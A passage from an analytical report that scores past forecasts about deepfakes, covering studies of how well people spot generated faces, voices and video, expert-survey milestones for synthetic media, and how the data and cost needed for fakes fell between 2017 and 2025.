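Typical fake videos were not consistently convincing. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 70 ten-second clips of people talking to the camera to 1,901 students. Half of the clips were fakes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a large research collection. The students spotted half of the fakes and recognised three-quarters of the real clips, for an overall accuracy of 63%. Other studies that the paper reviews found accuracies from 58% to 89%.

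In five experiments with 2,215 people, Groh and colleagues found that deepfakes of political speeches were harder to recognise when the voice came from the best text-to-speech software than when it came from an actor. Even so, Barrington and colleagues put accuracy in that study at 80% or more. They note that listeners know politicians' voices unusually well, which makes such fakes a poor guide to how well people recognise fakes of strangers.

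### Generated video

How well people can spot fully generated video depends heavily on what the clip shows. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips were real, and the rest were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person judged 18 clips and got 62.5% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

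Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 silent clips. Viewers spotted only 43% of the fakes that Veo 3 had made from written descriptions, but 79% of those that LTX Video had made by animating a still picture. Each technique was tested with only one model and six clips, so the gap may come from the models rather than the techniques. Viewers also mistook real footage for fake, especially footage of nature, where they recognised only 48% of the real clips.

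Viewers did much better in two other experiments. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, had Veo 3.1 recreate filmed physical events, such as someone pouring a drink. The 40 viewers saw every clip twice before answering and got 78.4% right.

*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real from generated ASMR videos, which are close-ups with soothing sounds such as tapping and brushing. Ten people were right 81% of the time when the fakes came from a fast version of Veo 3.1, and 87.5% of the time across four generators. They could hear any sound the videos had, and some of them were video-generation researchers, so ordinary viewers would probably do worse.

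The table puts these results side by side. Where a study reports both shares, the average gives them equal weight.

| Medium | Study | People | Fakes spotted | Real items recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits from a GAN | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Portraits from a diffusion model | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 57% | 74% | 65% |
| Cloned voices | Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
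| Cloned voices | Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Cloned voices | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| Face-swapped video | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Veo 3 video from text | Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 43% | 64% | 54% |
| LTX video from a picture | Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 79% | 64% | 72% |
| Generated everyday scenes | Xue and colleagues | 973 | – | – | 63% |
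| Generated physical events | Shi and colleagues | 40 | – | – | 78% |
| Generated ASMR (Veo 3.1) | Wang and colleagues | 10 | – | – | 81% |

If "convincing" means that people do little better than guessing when they try to tell fake from real, generated portraits were convincing by 2022 and cloned voices of strangers by October 2024. Some short, silent generated clips were convincing in 2025, but generated scenes in which objects pour, fall or collide still weren't in 2026. The portraits, voices and clips may have become convincing earlier than these dates, because an experiment can only test a tool that already exists.

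### Why the media arrived at different times

Portraits are the easiest fakes for software to generate. A portrait is a single frame, usually cropped close to the face, so nothing has to move and there is little background to get wrong. StyleGAN2 was also trained on 70,000 high-quality photographs of faces. A forger can generate hundreds of portraits and throw away the flawed ones, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did for their experiment. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* mentions that synthetic faces may also be convincing because they look more average and familiar than real ones, which people take as a sign that a face is real.

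Speech unfolds over time, so speech software has to get the rhythm and intonation right as well as the tone. Ivory and colleagues note that developers also released image generators earlier than voice generators. Copying a real person seems to help a great deal, since the cloned voices in experiments by Lavan and colleagues passed as human and the generic voices mostly didn't.

A face swap relies even more on real recordings, which supply the picture around the face and often the voice, so only the face and its edges have to look right. That helps explain why the best face swaps could fool most viewers in 2020, years before generated scenes became convincing.

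A video generator has to invent everything in the scene and keep it consistent. According to *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026), an earlier generation of open models could produce at most 25 frames, or about two seconds. Longer clips leave more time for mistakes. In one clip that Shi and colleagues tested, juice pours out of a dispenser but the level of the liquid never changes. Eye tracking showed that viewers followed the stream of juice the first time and looked at the level the second time. Someone who sees such a clip once in a feed could easily miss the mistake.

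Li reasoned in 2019 that only more data and some engineering were missing. His reasoning applied much better to face swaps than to whole scenes, but at the time people used "deepfakes" to mean face swaps.

### What did "perfect" mean?

Whether Li was right depends on how good a deepfake has to be to count as perfect. On a lenient reading, it is enough that experts can make a short clip that most viewers take for real. The difficult face swaps in the 2020 study met that standard. This was before the window Li gave at the conference, so that forecast was too late, but it overlaps with the window he gave on CNBC, so that one was right. Neither forecast deserves much credit on this reading, because Li himself said that some convincing examples already existed.

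A second reading, that anyone must be able to make a convincing clip, fits Li's words on CNBC better. Zao made face-swapping easy in 2019, but the results were far from perfect, and users could only put their faces into scenes chosen by the company. The clearest evidence that an ordinary product could make convincing video comes from 2025, when viewers failed to spot more than half of the clips that Veo 3 had made from text. Measured against that date, Li's forecast at the conference was about three years too early, and his forecast on CNBC was about five years too early.

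This second verdict is uncertain. Some face-swap app may have met the standard earlier without being tested, which would make Li's error smaller. But the 2025 test also made the software look better than it would in ordinary use, because five designers made the clips and kept the best ones, and the clips didn't have to resemble a particular person, as a deepfake must. If "perfectly real" means that viewers can do no better than guess on any kind of video, the forecast still has not come true.

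On the strictest reading, based on Li's remark to WBUR about the best possible algorithm, the forecast comes true only when no algorithm can detect the fakes. No experiment could prove that every conceivable algorithm fails, but one that works refutes the claim for the videos it was tested on. Leotta and colleagues tested 15 detectors on 20,445 videos of people from recent open generators. Detectors that analyse faces did far worse than on older deepfakes, but retraining them on the new videos closed the gap. The forecast is therefore not borne out on this reading, although the test left out closed systems such as Veo and Sora. Software can also detect fakes that people cannot, as one detector scored 97% on the same StyleGAN2 portraits that students judged with 49% accuracy.

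The final table shows both of Li's forecasts under all three readings, along with the other forecasts about realism and the tools used to achieve it.

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey median): video generated from a photograph | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | Too late |
| Unnamed expert: an easier face-swap program | Around the end of 2017 | One to two years | Ready in two months | Too late |
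| Chesney and Citron: fakes will grow more realistic | 2019 | None | They did | Right |
| Li: years until anyone can easily make a deepfake | Summer 2019 | "Years" | Zao launched on 30 August 2019 | Too late |
| Li at the MIT conference: perfect, read as a convincing short clip by experts | 18 September 2019 | September 2021 to September 2022 | Difficult face swaps fooled most viewers in 2020 | Too late |
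| The same, read as convincing and usable by anyone | 18 September 2019 | September 2021 to September 2022 | Clearest evidence from 2025 | Too soon |
| The same, read as indistinguishable to any algorithm | 18 September 2019 | September 2021 to September 2022 | Retrained detectors still work | Not borne out |
| Li on CNBC: "perfectly real", read as a convincing short clip by experts | 20 September 2019 | March to September 2020 | Difficult face swaps fooled most viewers in 2020 | Right |
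| The same, read as convincing and usable by anyone | 20 September 2019 | March to September 2020 | Clearest evidence from 2025 | Too soon |
| The same, read as indistinguishable to any algorithm | 20 September 2019 | March to September 2020 | Retrained detectors still work | Not borne out |
| Futurism: perfect tools for everyday users before the US election, read as convincing and usable by anyone | September 2019 | November 2020 | Clearest evidence from 2025 | Too soon |

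## How accurate were the forecasts that gave numbers?

Whether Hao Li's forecasts were right depends on what "perfect" meant. A forecast that gives a probability or a median date for a described event is easier to judge. Few people made such forecasts about synthetic media, and most of them were machine learning researchers answering surveys about when AI would be able to do particular tasks.

### Four media milestones from 2016

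*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that Levermore later scored. Of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine learning conferences, 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey had 32 "milestones", and a random subset of at least 24 researchers considered each one. Four milestones concern synthetic media. The dates in the table are counted from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey.

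| Milestone | What AI had to do | Researchers | Median wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Read out a written text so that the result "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener" | 43 | 9 years | Mid-2025 |
| Artist's song | Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | 41 | 10.8 years | March 2027 |
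| Hit song | Compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and deliver all of it as audio | 38 | 11.4 years | October 2027 |
| New angle | Watch a short video, build a 3D model of the scene and make a realistic video of it "from a substantially different angle" | 42 | 11.6 years | January 2028 |

Levermore's table shortens the last milestone to "Generate video from a photograph", which is misleading. The researchers were asked about a system that starts from a video, not a still picture. For example, it might use a video of someone walking through a house to make a video that takes a very different path through the same house.

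"Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to, so a public demonstration suggests that the task became feasible up to a year earlier.

The medians also depend on how the researchers were questioned. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. In the first group alone, the median answer for a 50% chance is 10 years for all four milestones, which means mid-2026.

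Researchers' forecasts for the hit song depended on how they were asked. Those asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median of 10. Those asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of only 28%, rather than the 50% that would have matched. Many researchers probably had no settled view and produced a number on the spot.

### How later surveys moved the dates

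Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers again, mostly in September and October 2019, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They kept the voice and hit-song milestones and dropped the other two. They replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is easier to check, and required the song to reach the Top 40, not just be good enough to reach it. Both changes made the milestones harder to meet, so if researchers' views had stayed the same, the forecast dates should have been later.

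The dates moved earlier, to a median wait of three years for the voice and five and a half for the hit song, or about late 2022 and spring 2025. But only 20 people answered about the voice and 14 about the song, and the wording of the question again affected the answers. Eleven other researchers gave probabilities instead, with a median of 15% for an AI song reaching the Top 40 within five years and 60% within ten.

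AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost exactly the same questions as the 2016 survey and received 738 responses between June and August. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander lists the median years from both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. The next table adds the 2019 dates. For 2016 and 2019, it uses the median answers of researchers who named years, because the averaged curves give slightly different dates.

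| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Artist's song | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 |
| Hit song | 2026 | 2025 | 2029 |
| New angle | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 |

The voice forecasts are hard to reconcile. In 2019, researchers expected the task to be publicly achieved by 2022. In 2022, a similar group expected it to become feasible only in 2027, although feasibility comes before public achievement and speech software had not got worse. The samples were small, the people were mostly different, and AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues changed too many questions for much of their data to be directly comparable. Even so, a five-year delay in the forecast suggests that the medians were much less precise than they look.

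Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 participants and around 250 estimates for each task. Their averaged curves gave at least a 50% chance that the artist's song would be feasible by 2028. The averaged curves from 2016 had reached 50% in March 2027, so the expected date had not moved any closer despite seven years of progress in AI.

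The researchers surveyed in 2023 were even more optimistic than those surveyed in 2022. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who named years expected a 50% chance of reaching the four media milestones 1.9 to 2.6 years sooner than in the previous survey. The confidence interval excluded zero change only for the new-angle video.

### When did AI reach the milestones?

Whether the voice milestone has been reached depends on who is listening. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, ordinary listeners did little better than guessing by October 2024, about seven months before the median date forecast in 2016. If the task became feasible up to a year before the experiments, the forecast was at most about a year and a half too late, a small error for a nine-year forecast.

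The milestone required an expert listener, but Lavan and colleagues tested ordinary ones. It also required AI to match a voice actor, who performs a text as well as sounding human. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, ordinary listeners still did better than guessing, and longer clips improved their accuracy. A full passage read to an expert is therefore a harder test than any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the milestone might already be feasible, but that they knew of nobody who had tested recent systems against it. If the milestone is read strictly, the listening experiments don't show that AI has reached it.

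If October 2024 is the right date, the oldest forecast, from 2016, was the most accurate. The 2019 forecast was about two years too early. The 2022 forecast was nearly three years too late, even though the researchers were surveyed only two years before the event.

AI reached the new-angle milestone much earlier than expected. Alexander dates it to 2021, and Levermore, in an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts it as reached by February 2023. The main advance was the neural radiance field, a method introduced in 2020. It trains a neural network on pictures taken from known camera positions to learn the colour and density of every point in a scene. Software can then work out how the scene would look from a new position.

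This method works best when the original camera saw most of the surfaces. In the survey's example, a different path through the house might pass the back of a sofa that the first video never showed, and the software would have to generate it. Someone who requires the method to handle that example could argue for a later date. The 2016 forecast was between six and seven years too late if we use Alexander's date, and still almost five years too late if we use February 2023.

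The two song milestones are harder to score. In April 2023 "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, spread widely online before streaming services removed it. It doesn't count as an artist's song made by AI, because a person wrote and performed it and used AI to change the voice. Companies that make song generators also have little reason to demonstrate a song that would count. The large record labels sued two of these companies in June 2024, and a public test of a fake Taylor Swift single would invite another lawsuit. This makes the forecasts hard to check, because researchers in the survey were supposed to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the task, and a scorer can mostly see only what laboratories chose to do.

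The 2019 forecast of a hit song missed its date of spring 2025, as no wholly AI-generated song had reached the US Top 40 by then. A chart entry would prove that a generated song was good enough, but a song can be good enough and still fail for lack of promotion. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country download sales. That doesn't settle whether AI can generate a Top 40 song, because topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than topping the main singles chart.

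The 2016 medians for the two songs, March and October 2027, have not yet arrived. Until then, the forecasts can be shown to be too late, but not too early. The simpler median of 10 years would have put both dates in mid-2026, and a scorer would already have to decide whether the forecasts were right. The choice between two reasonable ways of averaging the same answers therefore changes how many forecasts can be scored now.

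### Scoring the whole 2016 survey

Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21 across all 32 tasks, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. To see whether the dates were generally too early or too late, the Rethink Priorities analysis also scored some imaginary forecasters:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual dates | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
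| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers' actual dates scored better than all the alternatives. The shuffled dates scored worst, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But that comparison used a single random shuffle, and another might have scored better or worse.

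Levermore's published table makes it possible to score the four media milestones separately. He treated each as a 10% forecast for early 2023, and judged that only the new-angle video had happened. That milestone scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the other three score 0.01 each, so the average is 0.21. This matches the overall score only by coincidence, since almost all the error comes from the new-angle video.

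A single judgement can therefore change the result greatly. If a scorer decided that speech software had already met the voice milestone by February 2023, the media score would rise from 0.21 to 0.41, and the score for all 32 tasks would rise from 0.21 to 0.24. If the two songs had also been feasible, the overall score would be 0.29, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to every question.

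Levermore changed two judgements after readers challenged them, which moved the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. One concerned the strategy game StarCraft 2. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten professional players, but Levermore decided that "the best human players" meant the very best, and changed the verdict to false. The other concerned whether AI could explain the moves in any game that a machine plays well. A reader pointed out that ChatGPT could explain chess moves. Levermore tried ChatGPT on Scrabble and on an imagined Atari game, and changed the verdict to true.

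Other disputes remained. The transcription milestone specified a noisy room and a variety of accents, and one reader found that OpenAI's Whisper did worse than a typical person on such a recording, although it did very well on clear speech. Another milestone required a system to write a sorting program when "given only" a description and some examples, and readers disagreed about whether a model could qualify if its training data included sorting programs. Levermore judged that the high-school essay milestone had not been met because a teacher had marked ChatGPT's attempts below average, but later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had probably met it after the February 2023 cut-off.

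Scorers also disagree with each other. The Atari milestone required AI to outperform professional testers on every Atari game. Zhang and colleagues say DeepMind's Agent57 achieved it in March 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both count it as not achieved. Since experts disagree even about games with numerical scores, it is unsurprising that they disagree about what a listener can distinguish.

In an article published in June 2023, Alexander at first judges the forecasts favourably. He counts six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 researchers expected and six that came later, with no consistent bias. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

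That balance is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six early arrivals had medians of 2026, a year that had not yet passed. Nine milestones had medians before 2023, and only one, winning at poker, arrived by its median year. Three others arrived no more than about a year late, and the other five hadn't happened. A calibrated group would expect four or five of the nine to arrive on time.

Most of the overdue tasks involved games or robots, while the early ones were the new-angle video, transcription, programming, and answering or explaining things in words. Levermore saw the same pattern. The researchers expected too much from robots and game-playing programs and too little from software that produces text. They also underestimated progress on the one media task with a clear result.

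Alexander is much harsher about the 2022 survey. He counts nine milestones that AI had reached by mid-2023, all earlier than the surveyed researchers predicted. Eight fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had reached some of the nine before the survey began. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027.

However, the article lists the new-angle video as achieved in 2021 in its table for the 2016 survey, but as not yet achieved in its table for the 2022 survey. It is also inconsistent about transcription. If AI did reach both milestones on the dates in the first table, the 2022 researchers forecast eleven milestones too late, not nine. If it didn't, the number of milestones that arrived earlier than forecast in the 2016 survey falls from six to four.

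Alexander suggests that researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, and choose much the same wait whenever someone asks. A task "six years away" in 2016 would then still be six years away in 2022. Across all 32 tasks, the median date slipped by three years between the two surveys, half the six years his suggestion implies. The voice, artist's song and new-angle video dates slipped by only one year, and the hit song date by three. The media forecasts were therefore steadier than most, but the date for the new-angle video was already wrong by the second survey.

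### A lost election and five pictures

Unlike survey respondents, who each give one answer, people on a prediction platform can change their forecasts. On the Metaculus question about a politician blaming a lost election on a deepfake, the closing forecast of 1% was almost exactly right. The baseline score of −51.7 can be used to estimate how high the earlier forecasts were.

For a yes-or-no question that resolves as "no", Metaculus calculates the baseline score as 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the forecast probability, and averages it over time. A constant forecast of about 65% would give a score of −51.7. Since the forecast finished at 1%, it must have been above 65% for part of the time. If it had been near 1% for the last quarter of the period, its average score before that would have matched that of a constant forecast of about 75%.

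A constant forecast of 65% would have a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Forecasters may have reasoned that a losing politician risks nothing by blaming a deepfake, and that with so many elections in 2024, someone was bound to do it. The earlier forecasts, which were the ones people needed to plan for the 2024 elections, were poor.

Alexander made a numerical forecast of his own in June 2022, when he bet a reader of his blog $100 about image generators, which then often mixed up the parts of a complicated request. The bet listed five requests, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, for at least three of the five requests, a model could get every detail right in at least one of ten attempts.

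Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected to this and to details in the pictures, and a team of professional data labellers examined the results and agreed with them. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In 2025, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o met the conditions, and Alexander won.

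Alexander's forecast was right. The bet's terms were far more precise than those of any survey milestone, but they didn't prevent a dispute, because somebody still had to decide whether a picture matched its description. The fixed deadline helped because both sides could wait until better pictures ended the argument. Alexander won at even odds, so his implied Brier score is 0.25 or better.

The table gives verdicts for the main forecasts. For the survey forecasts, the horizon is the median date.

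| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: voice, judged by ordinary listeners | 2016 | Mid-2025 | Close to guessing in October 2024 | Too late, by about seven months |
| The same, judged by expert listeners | 2016 | Mid-2025 | Not shown by the listening experiments | Not borne out |
| Researchers: voice achieved in public, judged by ordinary listeners | 2019 | Late 2022 | Close to guessing in October 2024 | Too soon, by about two years |
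| Researchers: voice, judged by ordinary listeners | 2022 | 2027 | Close to guessing in October 2024 | Too late, by nearly three years |
| Researchers: new-angle video | 2016 | January 2028 | Achieved in 2021, by Alexander's dating | Too late, by six to seven years |
| Researchers: new-angle video | 2022 | 2027 | Achieved before the survey, by the same dating | Too late, by about six years |
| Researchers: artist's song | 2016 | March 2027 | No clear public test | Not yet due |
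| Researchers: hit song | 2016 | October 2027 | "Good enough" still disputable | Not yet due |
| Metaculus: a politician blames a loss on a deepfake (equivalent to a constant 65%) | 2023–2024 | Before 2025 | Did not happen | Not borne out |
| Alexander: image generators handle complicated requests | June 2022 | June 2025 | GPT-4o met the conditions | Right |

### What so few forecasts can show about calibration

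Of the four median forecasts about media made in 2016, only the one for voice has reached its predicted date so far. Whether it was right depends on who is listening, so these forecasts can't yet be used to measure calibration.

Waiting for all four milestones won't help much to judge the group's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated group would have a one-in-sixteen chance of seeing all four arrive before their median dates if the milestones were independent. The real chance is higher, because an advance in generating sound could bring the voice and both songs forward together.

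Reliably distinguishing a calibrated forecaster from one whose "50%" events happen 70% of the time would take roughly fifty independent forecasts. The later surveys don't add independent forecasts, because they asked new people about the same four events. The Metaculus questions and Alexander's bet concern other events, but different people made those forecasts, so pooling them would not measure the calibration of any actual forecaster or group.

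## Did fakes come to need less data, skill and money?

Forecasts about what a deepfake would need are easier to score than forecasts about realism, because people can count pictures, seconds of audio and dollars. But hardly anyone between 2017 and 2020 predicted specific amounts. Most forecasters described what a deepfake needed at the time, then predicted either that the requirements would fall or that they would stop most forgers.

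### Requirements from 2017 to 2020

The usual estimate was that a face swap needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target. Hao Li told MEL Magazine in 2019 that it took "about a thousand images", and that more were better. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020) called the technology widely available at low cost, but also said that making a deepfake typically took "hundreds or thousands of images". The New York Times reporter used 1,861 pictures of himself in 2018, which fits both estimates.

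Imitating a person's voice used to require long recordings. According to *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a model of one speaker needed about 20 hours of recordings for training, while a model of 108 speakers needed about 20 minutes from each.

The hardware was expensive too. In *Deepfakes*, a forecast for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Hwang (2020) noted that the usual processors cost a few thousand dollars each and that researchers had used up to eight for their best results.

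An amateur could make a deepfake with less, but not easily. In December 2019, Lee described spending two weeks and $552 to combine Mark Zuckerberg with Data, an android from *Star Trek*, in *I created my own deepfake* (2019). The Daily Dot (2019) reported that Lee collected hours of video, got an imperfect result, and showed that realistic fakes were still out of reach for most internet users. *Snapshot Paper* (2019), by advisers to the British government, had similarly concluded that September that good fakes took specialist skills and professional software, and that many also needed a human impersonator to supply the voice.

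### Why models needed less of the target

Much of what software must learn about a face or voice is the same for everyone, such as how lips move when they form a word. Early deepfake programs learned everything from pictures of the two people in the swap, so they needed many pictures. A pretrained model has already learned the shared features from other people, so it needs only enough material to learn what makes the target different.

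Arık and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained a speech model on 820 hours of recordings from 2,484 people. The model had about 25 million numbers shared by all speakers, plus a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each speaker. They then compared ways to add a new voice from a few samples. Adjusting only the embedding took about eight hours, while adjusting the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes. The fastest method used a second network to estimate the embedding directly from the recordings. It took less than four seconds, but the speech sounded slightly less natural and slightly less like the speaker.

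Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, also reduced the data needed to animate a new person's face. Comparable systems had needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, plus hours of computing, for each new person. The researchers first trained their system on videos of many people. In each training step, it received eight frames of one person and had to generate another frame from an outline of the facial features. The trained system could then animate someone new from a handful of photographs. One photograph gave a "reasonable" result, and a few more improved the likeness.

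The total amount of data needed to make a fake didn't fall, but most of it now came from people other than the target, and somebody else had already paid for most of the computing. Black Hat's *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (2020), the summary of a talk at a security conference, explains that training a model from scratch can take weeks or months on expensive machines. But researchers commonly publish their trained models, and adapting one takes less data, time and money.

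### How far the requirements fell

In June 2020, *Neural voice cloning with a few low-quality samples* (2020) reported that six samples, about 30 seconds of audio in total, were enough to mimic a speaker. The method in *Expressive Neural Voice Cloning* (2021) adapted a model to between one and 20 samples in up to six minutes on one processor. The convincing clones that Lavan and colleagues tested in October 2024 used about four minutes of speech each, more than the laboratory minimum but far less than 20 hours.

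Face fakes took longer to go from demonstration to useful product. The survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (April 2020) noted that new methods could steal an identity with a single profile picture, although more pictures often gave better results. *Towards Realistic Visual Dubbing with Heterogeneous Sources* (January 2022) still judged that such methods looked unnatural and that nobody could use them in practice on just any face.

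By September 2023, a journalist could make a video double by sending a company a two-minute clip, according to Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023). Users then typed what the double should say, which took no specialised skill. In *You can now create deepfake videos*, the political scientist Kai Arzheimer reports that he did much the same with a free trial and that it took about ten minutes after filming. The voice sounded slightly robotic.

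*MoDiTalker* (2024) presented a research system that could make a talking-head video from one picture. That December, *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake* (Brice, 2024) described a security chief who made a video of his company's president to warn colleagues about deepfakes. In late 2025, OpenAI's free Sora 2 app could copy a user's appearance and voice from a short phone recording (The Iowa Source, *It's Easier Than Ever to Make Your Own Deepfakes with Sora 2*).

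| Date | Type of fake | Material of the target | Time or price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Voice, one-speaker model | About 20 hours | – | Arık and colleagues |
| February 2018 | Voice, pretrained model | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to 8 hours | Arık and colleagues |
| 2018 | Face swap | 1,861 pictures | – | New York Times reporter |
| May 2019 | Animated face, in a laboratory | One photograph or a few | Brief extra training | Zakharov and colleagues |
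| December 2019 | Face swap | Hours of video | Two weeks, $552 | Lee |
| June 2020 | Voice, in a laboratory | About 30 seconds | 11 seconds | *Neural voice cloning with a few low-quality samples* |
| February 2021 | Voice, in a laboratory | 1 to 20 samples | Up to 6 minutes | *Expressive Neural Voice Cloning* |
| September 2023 | Video double | Two-minute clip | – | Axios |
| March 2024 | Talking face, in a laboratory | One picture | – | *MoDiTalker* |
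| October 2024 | Voice that passed as human | About 4 minutes | – | Lavan and colleagues |
| December 2024 | Video of a company president | – | $20 | Brice |
| Late 2025 | Video double | Short phone recording | Free | The Iowa Source |

These figures show the direction clearly but not the exact rate, because the fakes differ in kind and quality. For example, the $552 video and the $20 video made five years later are not equivalent. The smallest figures also come from laboratories, or from people who filmed themselves facing a camera as the company asked, while a forger has to use whatever footage of the target is available.

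The best fakes stayed expensive for longer. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (December 2023) argued that conventional media were often the easier choice for people spreading disinformation. Its example was a popular fake of Tom Cruise that took months of training, expensive processors and a skilled actor who could mimic Cruise. Axios had described the two-minute method three months earlier, so the example was by then a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary deepfake. RAND's conclusion may still have been right, since relabelling an old video costs almost nothing.

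### Could novices do it?

Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, gave 39 university students two hours to make a fake video of a member of the research team saying a sentence he had never said, using any software they found. Nine students (23%) produced both fake video and fake audio, but none of the results was realistic enough to convince five examiners, who knew the clips might be fake.

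The researchers then invited the same students back and told them which tools to use. This time 17 of 29 (59%) succeeded. The examiners thought the silent video looked realistic, but the voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin's and the lips were slightly out of sync.

The improvement suggests that finding the right software was a large part of the difficulty, but some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the less interested students dropping out. The students were also not typical of the public, because all had taken a course in computing or visual effects. The researchers also gave directions to anyone who got stuck. In early 2023, then, it was still an exaggeration to say that anyone could make a good deepfake with free software. The commercial service that Axios tried that September removed the steps where most of the students had got stuck.

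### Hwang's threat assessment

Tim Hwang, who had won the cocktail bet about the 2018 midterms, made the most detailed forecast of the data, skill and money that fakes would need. In July 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published his threat assessment, *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), which has the same main title as his report for the NATO centre two months earlier. He asked how quickly the technology was advancing, who would adopt it, and why a disinformation campaign would choose a deepfake when cruder fakes sometimes worked just as well.

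Hwang concluded that crude deepfakes would become easier to make as the tools turned into ordinary products, but that detectors could keep them "largely at bay". The greater threat over time would come from deepfakes that technically sophisticated actors tailored to a particular purpose. Even a moderately resourced campaign could get what it needed to make one. But the availability of data, the time needed to train a model, and the makers' need to avoid being traced would limit the use of tailored deepfakes in practice.

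Hwang explained the reasoning behind these conclusions more clearly in a report for the NATO centre. A popular app leaves thousands of examples online that researchers can use to train a detector, but a campaign that builds its own model leaves none and can hold its fake back until a crucial moment. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed the reassuring part of this argument, including Hwang's expectation that platforms would push deepfakes onto sites with few users.

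The CSET assessment made four recommendations:

- Companies and researchers should build a "zoo", a free collection of deepfakes found online, to improve detectors.
- Researchers should agree on standards for reporting progress in generative models, because inconsistent records made the threat hard to assess.
- Governments and charities should pay for easy detection apps, and journalists should get regular training.
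- The owners of public datasets should make them "radioactive", which means marking the data so that detectors can easily recognise the output of any model trained on it.

Hwang was right that crude deepfakes would become easier to make. By June 2025, *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* (2025) had shown that realistic fakes could be made with cheap, simple tools and limited resources.

The limits on data and training time lasted about three years for video, and they still held during the 2020 US election. Shortly before the vote, CSET highlighted an article that cited Hwang's three limits and said AI-generated videos had played "a very minor role", though this doesn't prove that the limits were the reason. By September 2023, a two-minute clip was enough, and the customer didn't have to train anything. For voices, the limit on data was already weak when Hwang wrote, since the 30-second result had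 come out a month earlier.

The wish to avoid attribution has lasted better as a constraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in two of the places most affected by computational propaganda. It lists legal fears and reputational harm among the constraints on people who made such propaganda. Hwang described something slightly different, but these concerns matter only to people who think someone might identify them. Better technology doesn't remove that risk. A widely used tool may make a fake harder to trace, but a commercial service may keep records of its customers.

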